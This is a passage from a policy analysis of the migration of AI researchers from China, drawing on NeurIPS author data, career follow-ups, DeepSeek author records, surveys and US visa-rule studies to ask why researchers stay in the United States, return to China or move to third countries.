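Of the 1,847 researchers from China who work abroad, about 1,250 are in the United States, which leaves roughly 600 in other countries. Those 600 are about 10 percent of all researchers from China in the sample, and almost a quarter of the 2,592 authors who work outside both China and the United States.

National totals limit where these 600 people can be. About 590 of the authors came from South Korea, and 77.2 percent of them, or about 450, work there. So only about 35 of the 487 researchers working in South Korea can be from other countries. The same calculation leaves about 310 foreigners in continental Europe, including Indians, Iranians and Americans. Even if every foreigner in both places were from China, at least 250 of the 600 would have to be in Britain, Singapore, Canada, Australia or other countries.

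An unknown but probably large share of the 600 are doctoral students who have not yet taken their first job. The figure measures how many researchers third countries host, but it is weak evidence of how many will stay.

Over three years, the American share fell by 10.6 points and China's rose by 12.1. The third-country share went from 11.6 to 10.1 percent, a change small enough to be chance. It should have risen if American barriers had mainly redirected people to third countries. So the people who in earlier years might have gone to the United States seem mostly to have stayed in China.

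This is only indirect evidence against deflection, because the 2022 and 2025 authors are largely different people, and some students could have moved to Singapore or Canada while others who would have gone there stayed in China. Although a smaller share of researchers from China now works abroad, the proportion of those abroad who work in third countries rather than the United States rose from 27 to 32 percent.

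Even small losses of these researchers from the United States would matter to other countries. If one in ten of the researchers from China who work in the United States moved to third countries, the number of researchers from China in those countries would grow by about a fifth.

### Who has left the United States

In their follow-up, Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three to institutions in other countries.

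The result is close to the past norm. Sheehan and Zhuang say that about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate used to stay long term. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that the country's success in keeping them was "honestly quite surprising", given how much relations with China had worsened.

With a sample of only 100, the true stay rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, and the share who went to China from 6 to 17 percent. Even 17 percent would not amount to a mass return. Co-authors may also influence one another's decisions, which would widen both ranges.

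The follow-up also helps explain the fall in the American share between 2022 and 2025. Even if all ten returnees left after 2022, a loss of 10 percent would lower the American share of researchers from China only from 31.8 to 28.6 percent, or about three points. The actual drop was more than ten points. Unless returns were far more common among people outside the 2019 group, most of the change must come from newer researchers who never went to the United States.

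They could well have been more common among younger people. The 100 had already published at a leading conference while at an American institution, so the sample leaves out anyone who earned an American doctorate and went home before 2019, as well as everyone who arrived later. It also includes people who were still students in 2019, some of whom may not yet have reached the point when researchers usually decide whether to return.

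Of the 87 who stayed, 40 were professors, 41 worked for companies and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of those at companies worked for seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Many had moved from universities to industry since 2019, so researchers from China who left American universities often went to American companies.

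The ten who went to Chinese institutions included two company founders, two leaders at large technology firms and five professors at top universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed were founders. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the people who go back are not a random selection, and that the number who return may understate what China gains from them.

### Why DeepSeek's staff look so different

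Johnston and Zegart's study of DeepSeek for the Hoover Institution seems to show that the United States is losing researchers to China. Among the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and had moved internationally, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had returned to China.

The results are compatible, because Johnston and Zegart's sample contains only people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 researchers from China train in the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home, and 20 of those 100 join one Chinese company. Every American-trained researcher at that company would have gone home, even though 90 percent of the original 1,000 stayed in the United States.

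The same problem affects the claim that a longer stay in the United States does not make people less likely to return. The group who stayed longest had only 13 people, all chosen because they had worked on DeepSeek's models, so the study could easily miss a strong effect.

DeepSeek's authors are better evidence about training in China. The 2026 update covers 356 authors across seven papers, the latest being the April 2026 paper on the V4 model. Johnston and Zegart found career records for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. That share was 55.2 percent a year earlier, so DeepSeek had not become more domestic as it grew.

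The domestic group includes some of the company's most important researchers. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them have no recorded affiliation outside China. A Chinese company can therefore build frontier models with many people who were never affected by foreign visa rules. The NeurIPS retention rate could not show this because it combines such people with returnees.

International experience is still common at DeepSeek and may be valuable. The other 126 authors with known careers had at least one foreign affiliation, and 80 of them had one in the United States. Those 80 were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, though a few famous papers can greatly raise an average like that. Citations to DeepSeek's own work have also risen quickly, which partly explains why the median citation count for all authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year.

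By subtraction, about 46 authors had worked or studied abroad without any American affiliation, more than a third of DeepSeek's researchers with international experience. However, an affiliation can be brief and does not always mean that the person moved.

Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, presents the study as evidence that China is producing its own frontier researchers and drawing back people who spent years in American institutions. The DeepSeek data support the first claim well. They also show that some researchers have returned from American institutions and now do important work in China, but not how common this is.

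### Frontier developers and the delay in the data

Less information is available about American frontier developers. 凤凰AI研究院 mentions two figures that do not depend on NeurIPS. According to a leaked list, 50 percent of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, the unit Meta set up to build its most advanced models, were from China. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

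Neither figure is directly comparable with the 36 percent at NeurIPS. Meta's list was short and covered people it had just recruited for a special project. OpenAI's list may include staff who did not do research. Even so, 15 percent is low, especially since one degree of any kind was enough to qualify. The NeurIPS figure may overstate how much some American frontier developers depend on researchers from China.

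The 2025 data are also too early to show the effect of recent American policy. IANS reports a warning that many of the authors decided to study or work in the United States several years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. A student who chose Beijing or Singapore over California in the autumn of 2025 will probably not have a NeurIPS paper until 2027 or later. Researchers already settled in the United States can leave sooner, so their departures would appear first in an update of the 100 careers.

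## What researchers say decides where they go

Career data show where researchers from China end up, but not why. Several teams have asked the researchers. The main survey of AI researchers' plans dates from autumn 2019, and less than a fifth of respondents were from China.

### The 2019 survey

Between September 16 and October 13, 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17 percent) completed the survey. The results appeared in *Skilled and Mobile* and, at greater length, in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

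Respondents saw a list of countries, excluding the one where they lived, and marked each one to which they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving" within three years.

| Country | Share of non-residents who saw more than a 25% chance of moving there | Respondents already living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 209 |
| Britain | 35% | 54 |
| Canada | 28% | 22 |
| Switzerland | 25% | 22 |
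| France | 16% | 25 |
| China | 10% | 21 |
| Singapore | 8% | 3 |
| Australia | 6% | 5 |

Germany is missing because the questionnaire did not offer it as an option, although as many respondents lived there as in Canada or Switzerland. The survey therefore cannot show whether Germany is more or less attractive than its neighbours.

These percentages show how many people saw more than a 25 percent chance of moving to each country, not how many will move. People could mark several countries, and a mark could mean a chance of 26 percent or 90 percent. If the 58 percent of non-residents who marked the United States each had a chance just above 25 percent, about 15 percent of non-residents would move there.

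Respondents living in the United States were also the least likely to expect to leave. Of these, 37 percent marked no other country, compared with 23 percent in Germany, 21 percent in France and between 14 and 17 percent in Britain, Canada, Switzerland and China. Still, nearly two-thirds of the researchers in the United States thought there was a real chance they would leave within three years.

### What respondents from China said

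Eighty-four respondents had a first degree from China, more than from any country except the United States. Of these, 53 percent put their chance of moving to China above 25 percent. Among people with first degrees from elsewhere, the average was around 5 percent. China's low overall score therefore combines strong interest from people who had studied there with very little from anyone else.

The United States appealed to every group, with between 53 and 84 percent of each marking it. Switzerland and France had a narrower appeal, and were most popular among people with first degrees from other European countries, such as Britain and Germany, and least popular among those with Chinese or American first degrees. Switzerland's 25 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers from China it could attract. The answers do not show whether these researchers disliked the idea of living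 in Switzerland or had never considered it.

The figures for people from China are rough. The 53 percent figure is based on at most 84 people, so its margin of error is at least 11 percentage points. Only 21 respondents lived in China, so each one accounts for almost five percentage points in any figure about residents. The survey also covered only people who had already published at a leading conference, so it missed nearly all the students in China who were still choosing where to do a doctorate.

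Respondents were also somewhat more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and their papers had less citation impact. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that people with a poor opinion of the United States or Britain may have ignored a survey sent by universities in those countries. The survey predates the pandemic, the AI boom and today's visa rules, so its country figures describe opinion in 2019.

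### The reasons they gave

Respondents also marked the factors that mattered to them when they considered moving abroad. They could choose as many as they liked.

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Personal relations in the destination | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to move | 47% |
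| Immigration difficulties where they lived | 24% |

The first result seems to be only limited evidence that work comes first, because the option was very broad. The questionnaire gave an offer from "an attractive organization" as an example, and few researchers would move abroad without one. Pay, colleagues and computing capacity were not separate options, so readers cannot tell from the 91 percent which of them a country would need to improve.

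The last figure understates how much immigration difficulties matter to foreigners, because it includes people living in their own country, who don't face them. Among respondents working outside the country of their first degree, 40 percent of those in the United States named these difficulties, compared with 31 percent in Canada, 21 percent in Britain and 14 percent in Switzerland. Some of these groups were very small.

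Respondents in Asia were less likely to care about personal ties (36 percent, against around 64 percent in Europe and North America) and politics (41 percent, against around 66). Fewer than 50 respondents lived in Asia, and some of them were in South Korea, Japan, India or Singapore. Zwetsloot and colleagues broke down the reasons by where people lived, not where they had first studied, so the survey does not show whether researchers from China had different priorities from everyone else.

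In response to a separate question, 69 percent of respondents in the United States said visa and immigration problems seriously hindered AI research in their country, compared with 44 percent in Britain, 29 percent in Canada and 16 percent in China. Lower figures may reflect easier rules, but also less demand for foreign researchers.

Good research alone does not seem to be enough to attract foreigners. *Skilled and Mobile* cites a 2012 poll of 2,314 readers of the journal Nature, mostly in America and Europe. More than 60 percent expected China to produce the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8 percent said they would move there.

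### Why doctoral graduates left the United States

People who have moved can explain a decision they actually made. In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed people who had recently earned AI doctorates at 20 leading American universities. They received 254 replies, a response rate of 11 percent. Only 43 respondents were working outside the United States.

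Of these 43 people, 58 percent called job opportunities abroad "extremely relevant" to their decision to leave, 57 percent said the same about family and friends, and 33 percent said it about the American immigration system. The CSET report's summary gives 60 percent for jobs and *Skilled and Mobile* gives 58, a difference of one person in a group this small.

The share of people who cite immigration depends on how they are asked. Aiken and colleagues first asked people to explain in their own words why they had left, and 23 percent mentioned immigration. When people then saw it on a list of factors, 59 percent called it at least somewhat relevant.

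Family and immigration reasons also overlap. Among those for whom immigration was relevant, 44 percent reported visa or status problems affecting a spouse or other relative. Someone who leaves because their partner cannot get a work permit could reasonably cite family, career or visas as the reason.

Sixty percent of the non-citizens still working in the United States had also experienced significant immigration difficulties, and more than three-quarters of them said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Even so, 74 percent of the temporary residents planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship.

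The survey provides little evidence about returning to China. It reached only 21 people born there, 15 of whom saw some chance of going back. CSET had trouble finding email addresses for graduates working in China, who made up 17 percent of the people without a usable address but only 1 percent of those with one. The survey therefore largely missed the people who could have explained why they went home.

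Aiken and colleagues asked people what they would have done if they had not enrolled in an American doctoral programme. Britain was the most popular foreign alternative overall, but among respondents born in China, the most common alternative was China itself, followed by doing something else in the United States. This group was tiny and was recalling a choice made years earlier, but its answers fit the NeurIPS data, in which the American share fell as the Chinese share rose.

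### How much suspicion matters

Two later surveys asked about the China Initiative, a programme that the US Department of Justice launched in 2018 to counter economic espionage. It led to investigations of many academics, often over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. The government dropped the name in early 2022.

For *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021), Lee and Li surveyed professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at 83 American universities between May and July 2021. Of the 658 who identified as Chinese, 42.2 percent felt that the US government racially profiled them, compared with 8.6 percent of the other scientists. Far fewer of the Chinese scientists felt profiled by their university (12.2 percent) or their colleagues (10.9 percent).

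Among Chinese scientists who were not American citizens, 42.1 percent said that the investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7.1 percent of other non-citizens. Scientists who felt profiled were more likely to consider leaving, but the correlation was only 0.32, so feeling profiled accounts for about a tenth of the variation in answers about leaving.

*New Research Reveals Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (Committee of 100, 2021) quotes a chemistry professor with nearly 20 years in the United States. The professor said the investigations made them feel unwelcome and "seriously consider moving to China" if the trend continued.

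In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) found even more anxiety among the 1,304 academics of Chinese origin they surveyed at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Junior professors and holders of federal grants were especially likely to have considered leaving. But 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

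Neither survey was limited to AI, and both included people of Chinese descent who earned their first degree in the United States. Both had sponsors with a stake in the subject. Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, helped run the first. The Asian American Scholar Forum commissioned the second. It formed in response to the arrest of the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. Xie and colleagues warn that people with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, and that both likely sources of bias would exaggerate the harm.

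Fear can also change what people do without making them move. Among academics who had held federal grants, 45 percent told Xie and colleagues that they now wanted to avoid applying for them. Migration studies would show no change in these people's careers, even if their research suffered.

### What people have said since 2025

Newer evidence about AI researchers comes mostly from interviews. Nikkei Asia spoke to several Chinese doctoral students at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego in December 2025, for an article that KrASIA republished. A student at Princeton was considering a job at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, because distrust of the US government made American employers seem uncertain and because China also offered work at the frontier of AI. The student had also considered Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, but had heard a rumour that its staff could not use the same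 cloud services as their American colleagues.

Another student, at the University of Florida, had noticed the same tension but was considering American permanent residence and a job at a defence technology company. A third, at the University of Texas, estimated that 70 percent of the AI researchers they knew stayed in the United States and 30 percent returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang found a lower rate of return among the 100 researchers they followed. The student's acquaintances may be younger or unrepresentative.

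Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* mentions another professional reason to leave, the "bamboo ceiling", or the barriers to promotion that people of Asian origin face. These barriers could lead people to leave even where American pay is much higher. Professional and political reasons can also overlap, since someone who expects prejudice to limit their career might give professional opportunity as their reason for going.

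The available surveys from this period cover other groups. *Before the Exodus?* reports on 916 young biomedical scientists in the United States, surveyed soon after the government changed its science funding policies in early 2025. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the country was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. According to the AAU, an association of American research universities, the share fell most among Europeans, followed by Indians and Latin Americans. People from China may have been less affected by the new policies, or they may already have doubted before 2025 that they would stay.

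Students still choosing where to go seem to be giving more weight to immigration rules. QS's *Chinese students are prioritising outcomes when making study decisions* reports that the importance they place on post-study work visas has risen by 14 percentage points since 2022, while the importance they place on graduate employment has risen by 11. High-quality teaching is still their first priority. QS, best known for its university rankings, surveyed students in all subjects, so future AI researchers may have different priorities.

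### Comparing answers with behaviour

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which economists infer from what people do. The two can be roughly compared for researchers from China.

In 2019, 53 percent of those surveyed saw more than a 25 percent chance of moving to China within three years. If their estimates were accurate, at least 13 percent of the whole group should have moved there by the end of 2022, or 21 percent if the average chance among that 53 percent was 40 percent. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019, only ten were in China after six years.

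The comparison suggests that many people who see a serious chance of returning do not go back, at least not within a few years. The comparison is imperfect, because the survey included people in Canada, Europe and elsewhere, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed only those at American institutions. The pandemic also disrupted many plans.

In the rest of science, too, far more researchers have thought about leaving the United States than have returned to China. SCCEI reports that 1,409 scientists returned to China in 2022, up from 31 in 2004, and that more than half of all returnees over the period came from the United States. Xie and colleagues still describe the number who have gone back as very small relative to all scientists and engineers of Chinese origin in America, while 61 percent of academics told them they had thought about leaving.

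People's moves are an imperfect guide to their preferences too, because they can choose only from the options they have. *Will the US Keep the Best and the Brightest (as Postdocs)?* (Ganguli and Gaulé, 2020) notes that a student may plan to go home after failing to find a job in the United States. AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026) cites federal data showing that new international enrolment at American universities fell 17 percent in autumn 2025. Some of the students who didn't enrol may have preferred another country, while others may have wanted to come but been unable to get a visa.

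### Why a low-ranked reason can decide

Respondents in these surveys put immigration well below work, but a reason that ranks low in general can still have a large effect on a particular choice. A government that wants more researchers therefore can't conclude from the surveys that visas matter little.

Suppose a researcher from China has just finished a doctorate and has job offers in California and Toronto. She scores each out of 100, with up to 50 points for the work, 25 for pay, 15 for being near family and friends, and 10 for the ease and security of the visa.

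| | Maximum | California | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| Pay | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| Family and friends | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Visa | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 77 |

If the researcher left visas out of her scoring, California would beat Toronto by 72 points to 67. She chooses Toronto because of visas, even though she would truthfully tell a survey that they matter least to her and work matters most. If the United States improved its visas enough to raise its visa score from 2 to 6, she would choose California.

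Visa rules are also what the Canadian government could change soonest. But someone who gave the work in Toronto only 25 points would still choose California, by 74 to 60, and even a perfect Canadian visa would not change that. The effect of a policy therefore depends on how many people have two or more offers they rate almost equally. We can't learn that number by asking people which reasons are important.

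A visa can also be a requirement rather than one advantage among several. If the United States refuses a researcher's visa application, she cannot accept a job offer in California, however much she likes the laboratory. A delay can have the same effect if the employer will not wait.

### What choice experiments have found

A choice experiment can measure how people trade one advantage against another. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary job offers and vary the details at random. If everything else varies independently of the visa, the difference in how often people choose jobs with and without a secure visa measures the visa's effect.

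The study closest to the subject is a 2013 experiment by Zeithammer and Kellogg, which Ganguli and Gaulé describe. It presented about 300 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering at American universities with hypothetical jobs that differed in salary, location and type of work. The students tended to stay in the United States because salaries there were much higher, not because they preferred to live there. If that is still true, better pay in China would draw some of them home even if American visa rules stayed the same.

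Ganguli and Gaulé surveyed 1,605 chemistry doctoral students at American universities in 2017. They asked the students to compare pairs of hypothetical postdoctoral positions, so that the answers didn't depend on which jobs the students could get. When only one of the two universities was American, foreign students were 13 percentage points more likely than American students to strongly prefer it, after allowing for the universities' rankings. About 30 percent of the foreign students had first degrees from China, but the result covers all foreign students.

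In *Nativist policy*, Duch, Laroze and colleagues tested how anti-immigrant policies affect where university students in Chile, Britain, India and China would choose to work. Each student chose between two imaginary destinations, some of which had policies such as visa restrictions on Muslims or the deportation of illegal immigrants. These policies put off the Chilean and British students but had little effect on the Indian and Chinese ones.

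This seems to contradict the surveys about the China Initiative, but the policies in the experiment were not aimed at Chinese people. A student may not mind restrictions on others but still worry a lot about losing their own visa. Duch and colleagues also studied students in general, who had not decided to move abroad and might never do so.

### A survey that would settle the matter

A better study would run a choice experiment on the two groups whose decisions matter most: students in China applying for doctorates, and researchers from China about to finish one in China or abroad. It would recruit them through their universities instead of conference papers, and record their citizenship and first degree.

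The imaginary offers should vary in laboratory quality, access to compute, pay, visa length and security, a partner's right to work and any research security checks. Each set of offers should include a realistic option in China. Without one, the experiment could show that stricter American visa terms lead a student to prefer Singapore to California, but not whether the student would go to Singapore or stay in Beijing.

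Such a study would need to be much larger than existing studies. Measuring the difference between two groups to within five percentage points would require nearly 800 people in each, but the 2019 survey had 84 respondents from China in total. Researchers should repeat the study every few years, because Chinese laboratories and American rules have both changed greatly since 2019.

They should also find out where the same people are working three and six years later. If those who chose the secure visa in the experiment were also more likely to move when real visa rules changed, governments could rely much more on what researchers say.

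## What happens when the United States tightens its rules

The United States has put up several barriers since 2018. Economists have compared the people affected with similar people who were not, which gives evidence of actual responses instead of the hypothetical ones collected in surveys. Each rule applies at a particular career stage, so one that keeps out a new doctoral student may not affect a professor who arrived ten years earlier.

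### Student visas

Most foreign doctoral students enter the United States on an F-1 student visa. In 2018 the State Department shortened these visas for Chinese students in sensitive scientific fields, as Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building a Wall Around Science*. Students whose visas have expired can usually stay and finish their degrees, but if they leave the country, they need a new visa to return. The shorter visas therefore made it risky to visit family or attend a conference abroad.

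In May 2020, President Trump issued a stricter rule, Proclamation 10043. It bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research in the United States if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. It exempts undergraduates. President Biden left the order in place, and it has no end date. The government has not published a list of the institutions, so some applicants cannot tell whether the order covers them until they apply.

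In 2025 the US government also began revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government, KrASIA reports. But that same year Trump promised to admit 600,000 Chinese students. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so applicants have to guess how officials will treat them long after they arrive.

### Prosecutions and disclosure rules

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which alarmed many of the academics surveyed in 2021, produced only 77 cases before it ended in 2022, according to an MIT Technology Review count that Flynn and colleagues cite. So few prosecutions could change many careers only by frightening people who were never charged.

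The laws behind the programme remain in force after its end. Scientists who apply for federal grants must still disclose foreign posts and funding, and prosecutors can still charge those who lie about them. A 2022 law also bars members of certain foreign recruitment programmes, including Chinese ones, from federally funded projects. These rules matter most to university researchers, because companies depend much less on federal grants.

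### Work visas and the two fees

A graduate who wants a job at an American company usually needs an H-1B visa, which the employer must petition for. The government grants up to 85,000 new visas a year under a cap, and holds a lottery when employers ask for more. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so a new professor avoids the lottery that a classmate joining Nvidia has to enter.

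According to the law firm Fragomen, the Department of Homeland Security proposed in September 2025 to give people better odds in the H-1B visa lottery if their wages are high for their occupation and area. The department made the change final that December. It should help experienced researchers at frontier developers more than new graduates at start-ups.

The most accomplished researchers can avoid the lottery by applying for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit. NeurIPS authors are probably more likely to qualify than most engineers. Even so, a Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that O-1 holders "should be OK" but that nobody could be sure what Trump would do.

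In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 payment on some new H-1B petitions filed after September 21, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. Immigration officials later clarified that the payment would not normally apply to people already in the country who changed from a student visa to an H-1B, as Employment Law Worldview's *Update to the New $100,000 H-1B Fee* explains. It therefore fell mainly on employers hiring directly from abroad.

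On June 8, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the court reasoned that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can impose. In July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump renewed the fee in September along with other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). The renewal runs to September 2027, but as of September 21, 2026, the court order still prevented the government from collecting the fee (Brown Immigration Law, *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027*).

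A second fee would affect many more researchers from China. In August 2026 the government proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts toward the cap, including those for people with American advanced degrees. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) presents the fee as a way to recover some of the cost of running the immigration system. Alma's *DHS proposed $103,265 H-1B fee* points out that the fee would apply to students already in the country and that a final rule could be ready for the 2027 lottery.

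The table shows how the rules would treat four researchers from China, all Chinese citizens using H-1B visas.

| Researcher | Lottery | 2025 fee (blocked) | Fee proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finishes a doctorate in Beijing and joins Google in California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finishes a doctorate in Beijing and takes a post at Stanford | No | Yes | No |
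| Works at Google and extends an existing H-1B | No | No | No |

The proposed fee comes to about $17,000 a year when spread over six years, the usual maximum for an H-1B. A frontier developer could easily pay that for someone it badly wanted, but a start-up might not. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects demand to fall so much that employers might not use all 85,000 visas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). There would then be no need for a lottery, and a rich company could be surer of getting a visa than it is now.

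### Where Chinese students went after 2016

Economists call a rule change a natural experiment when it affects some people but not others like them. They measure how much each group's behaviour changed and subtract one change from the other. Suppose the share of Chinese students choosing America fell from 30 to 25 percent, while the share of other students fell from 20 to 19 percent. The first share fell by five percentage points and the second by one, so the estimated effect is a drop of four points. The method assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the new rule.

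Flynn and colleagues applied it to CVs that scientists had posted on ORCID, a website for academics. They studied 129,223 people who began doctorates in science, engineering or medicine between 2008 and 2019, and 50,890 graduates of American universities. A computer program identified ethnically Chinese people by their names, and everyone else formed the comparison group. They adjusted for differences between years and fields and, for the doctoral students, between the countries where they had studied before.

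| Outcome | Average for everyone in the sample | Change for ethnically Chinese people from 2016, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Began a doctorate in the United States | 23.9% | −3.5 points |
| Began a doctorate in another English-speaking country | 16.9% | +2.2 points |
| Took first job in the United States after an American degree | 85.3% | −3.6 points |
| Took first job in another English-speaking country after an American degree | 2.6% | +0.8 points |

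The first result amounts to a 15 percent drop in enrolment in American doctoral programmes, and the third to a 4 percent drop in graduates staying to work. The two groups followed similar trends before 2016, which makes the comparison more believable.

This is the best evidence for deflection. Among doctoral students, the gain in other English-speaking countries was about three-fifths of the American loss, and Britain alone gained 0.9 points. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in the tendency to enrol in China. Among graduates looking for work, the gain in other English-speaking countries was less than a quarter of the American loss. Many of the remaining graduates may have gone home, but the study does not report how many.

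New visa rules cannot explain the whole decline, because it began in 2016 and the main restrictions came in 2018. The refusal rate for Chinese student visa applicants did not jump in 2016 either. Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China also became less likely to choose the United States, by 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 points for those who had.

Local politics seems to have mattered too. Enrolment fell by 3.5 points at universities in Republican-leaning states but did not fall in Democratic-leaning ones. Flynn and colleagues also obtained application records from one university in each group. Relative to other applications, those from Chinese citizens fell by about a third at the university in the Republican-leaning state and did not fall at the other. They conclude that many students stayed away because they expected hostility. Two universities are too few to establish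 this on their own, but the drop in applications shows that some people ruled out a university before any official had considered their visa.

The study therefore tests the effect of several years of worsening relations and cannot isolate the effect of any single rule. American hostility is also hard to separate from China's growing appeal, because nearly all students educated in China have Chinese names. But the share fell among students with Chinese names who were educated elsewhere, and Chinese enrolment did not rise, which suggests that hostility was part of the cause.

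Computing was only one of eleven fields, so it is unclear how far the results apply to elite AI researchers. Many leading AI researchers come from the top tenth of universities, and the estimated decline among ethnically Chinese students from those universities was 5.7 points. That is larger than the overall decline, but the margin of error is wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. The political pattern suggests a smaller effect on elite AI researchers, since Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are all in Democratic-leaning states.

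Even 5.7 points is only about half of the drop from 2022 to 2025 in the share of NeurIPS researchers from China who work in the United States. The two studies also differ on where people went instead. Third countries gained students in the late 2010s, but their share of AI researchers from China did not rise after 2022. One likely reason is that students who turned down the United States in 2022 had more good AI laboratories to choose from at home than those who did so in 2017. If so, the same US barrier now leads more people to stay in China and fewer to move to a third country.

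The damage includes lower research output as well as migration. Compared with similar colleagues, ethnically Chinese scientists working in the United States published about 8 percent fewer papers after 2016 and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. In AI, the second figure would be hard to interpret because many people stop publishing when they join a company. Scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research showed no clear decline in output.

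### Where refused workers and their jobs went

Two studies of H-1B visas cover people further along in their careers. In 2017 the government tightened its criteria for skilled workers. Among other changes, officials stopped relying on earlier approvals when people applied to extend their stay. Denials of employers' petitions rose 41 percent between the third and fourth quarters of that fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets*.

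Brinatti and Guo (2024), in *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, estimate that tighter U.S. rules raised skilled applications to Canada in 2018 by 30 percent. They used American and Canadian visa records to compare groups of potential migrants more and less affected by the rules, before and after the change. Computer scientists were especially affected, according to Marginal Revolution's *Canada Poaches Talent that Competes with American Workers* (2023).

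The 30 percent is a share of Canadian applications, so it does not measure what proportion of the people refused by the United States went to Canada. Most H-1B workers are from India, and few of them do frontier research. Leading AI researchers are more likely to avoid the stricter criteria because they have O-1 visas or university jobs outside the cap. The study is more relevant to the engineers who build and run AI systems, for whom Canada was a realistic alternative.

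Employers can also respond by moving jobs abroad. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied American multinational companies after the government cut the number of H-1B visas in 2004. Companies that had relied heavily on these visas increased employment at their foreign offices by 27 percent more than companies that had not, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

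For every ten visas the government refused, companies hired about four people abroad, and the most international companies hired nine. Hiring abroad grew most in Canada, India and China, so some of the jobs that American rules kept out of the country went to China.

Google, Microsoft and Meta resemble the most international companies in Glennon's study because they already have laboratories abroad. If the United States refused a visa to a researcher from China, one of these companies could offer that person a job in London or Toronto. Counting researchers by where their employer is headquartered would not show this change, because the researcher would still work for an American company. But Glennon counted all kinds of employees, and a team training a large model may find it harder to work across several countries than a team writing ordinary software.

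### When employers set the limits

Employers impose some limits themselves, partly because of export rules. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent resident, American law treats this as an export to China, and the company may need a licence. It may find it simpler to keep the employee off the project. Even a rumour of such limits, like the one about cloud services at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, can affect a researcher's choice of job.

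An employer's statements about China can also influence researchers' choices. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua, joined the American frontier developer Anthropic in October 2024 and left for Google DeepMind in 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao gives this as about 40 percent of the reason for leaving: "I strongly disagree with the anti-china statements Anthropic has made." Yao objected especially to an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation".

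By this account, more than half of the decision had other causes, and Yao still recommends Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. Yao also stayed with an American-owned company. Anthropic lost a researcher, but a count by employer's headquarters would show no change. The case shows that an employer's public position can cost it staff even when no rule stops them from working there. (Another researcher called Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent, and news reports can easily confuse the two.)

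### Why most settled researchers stayed

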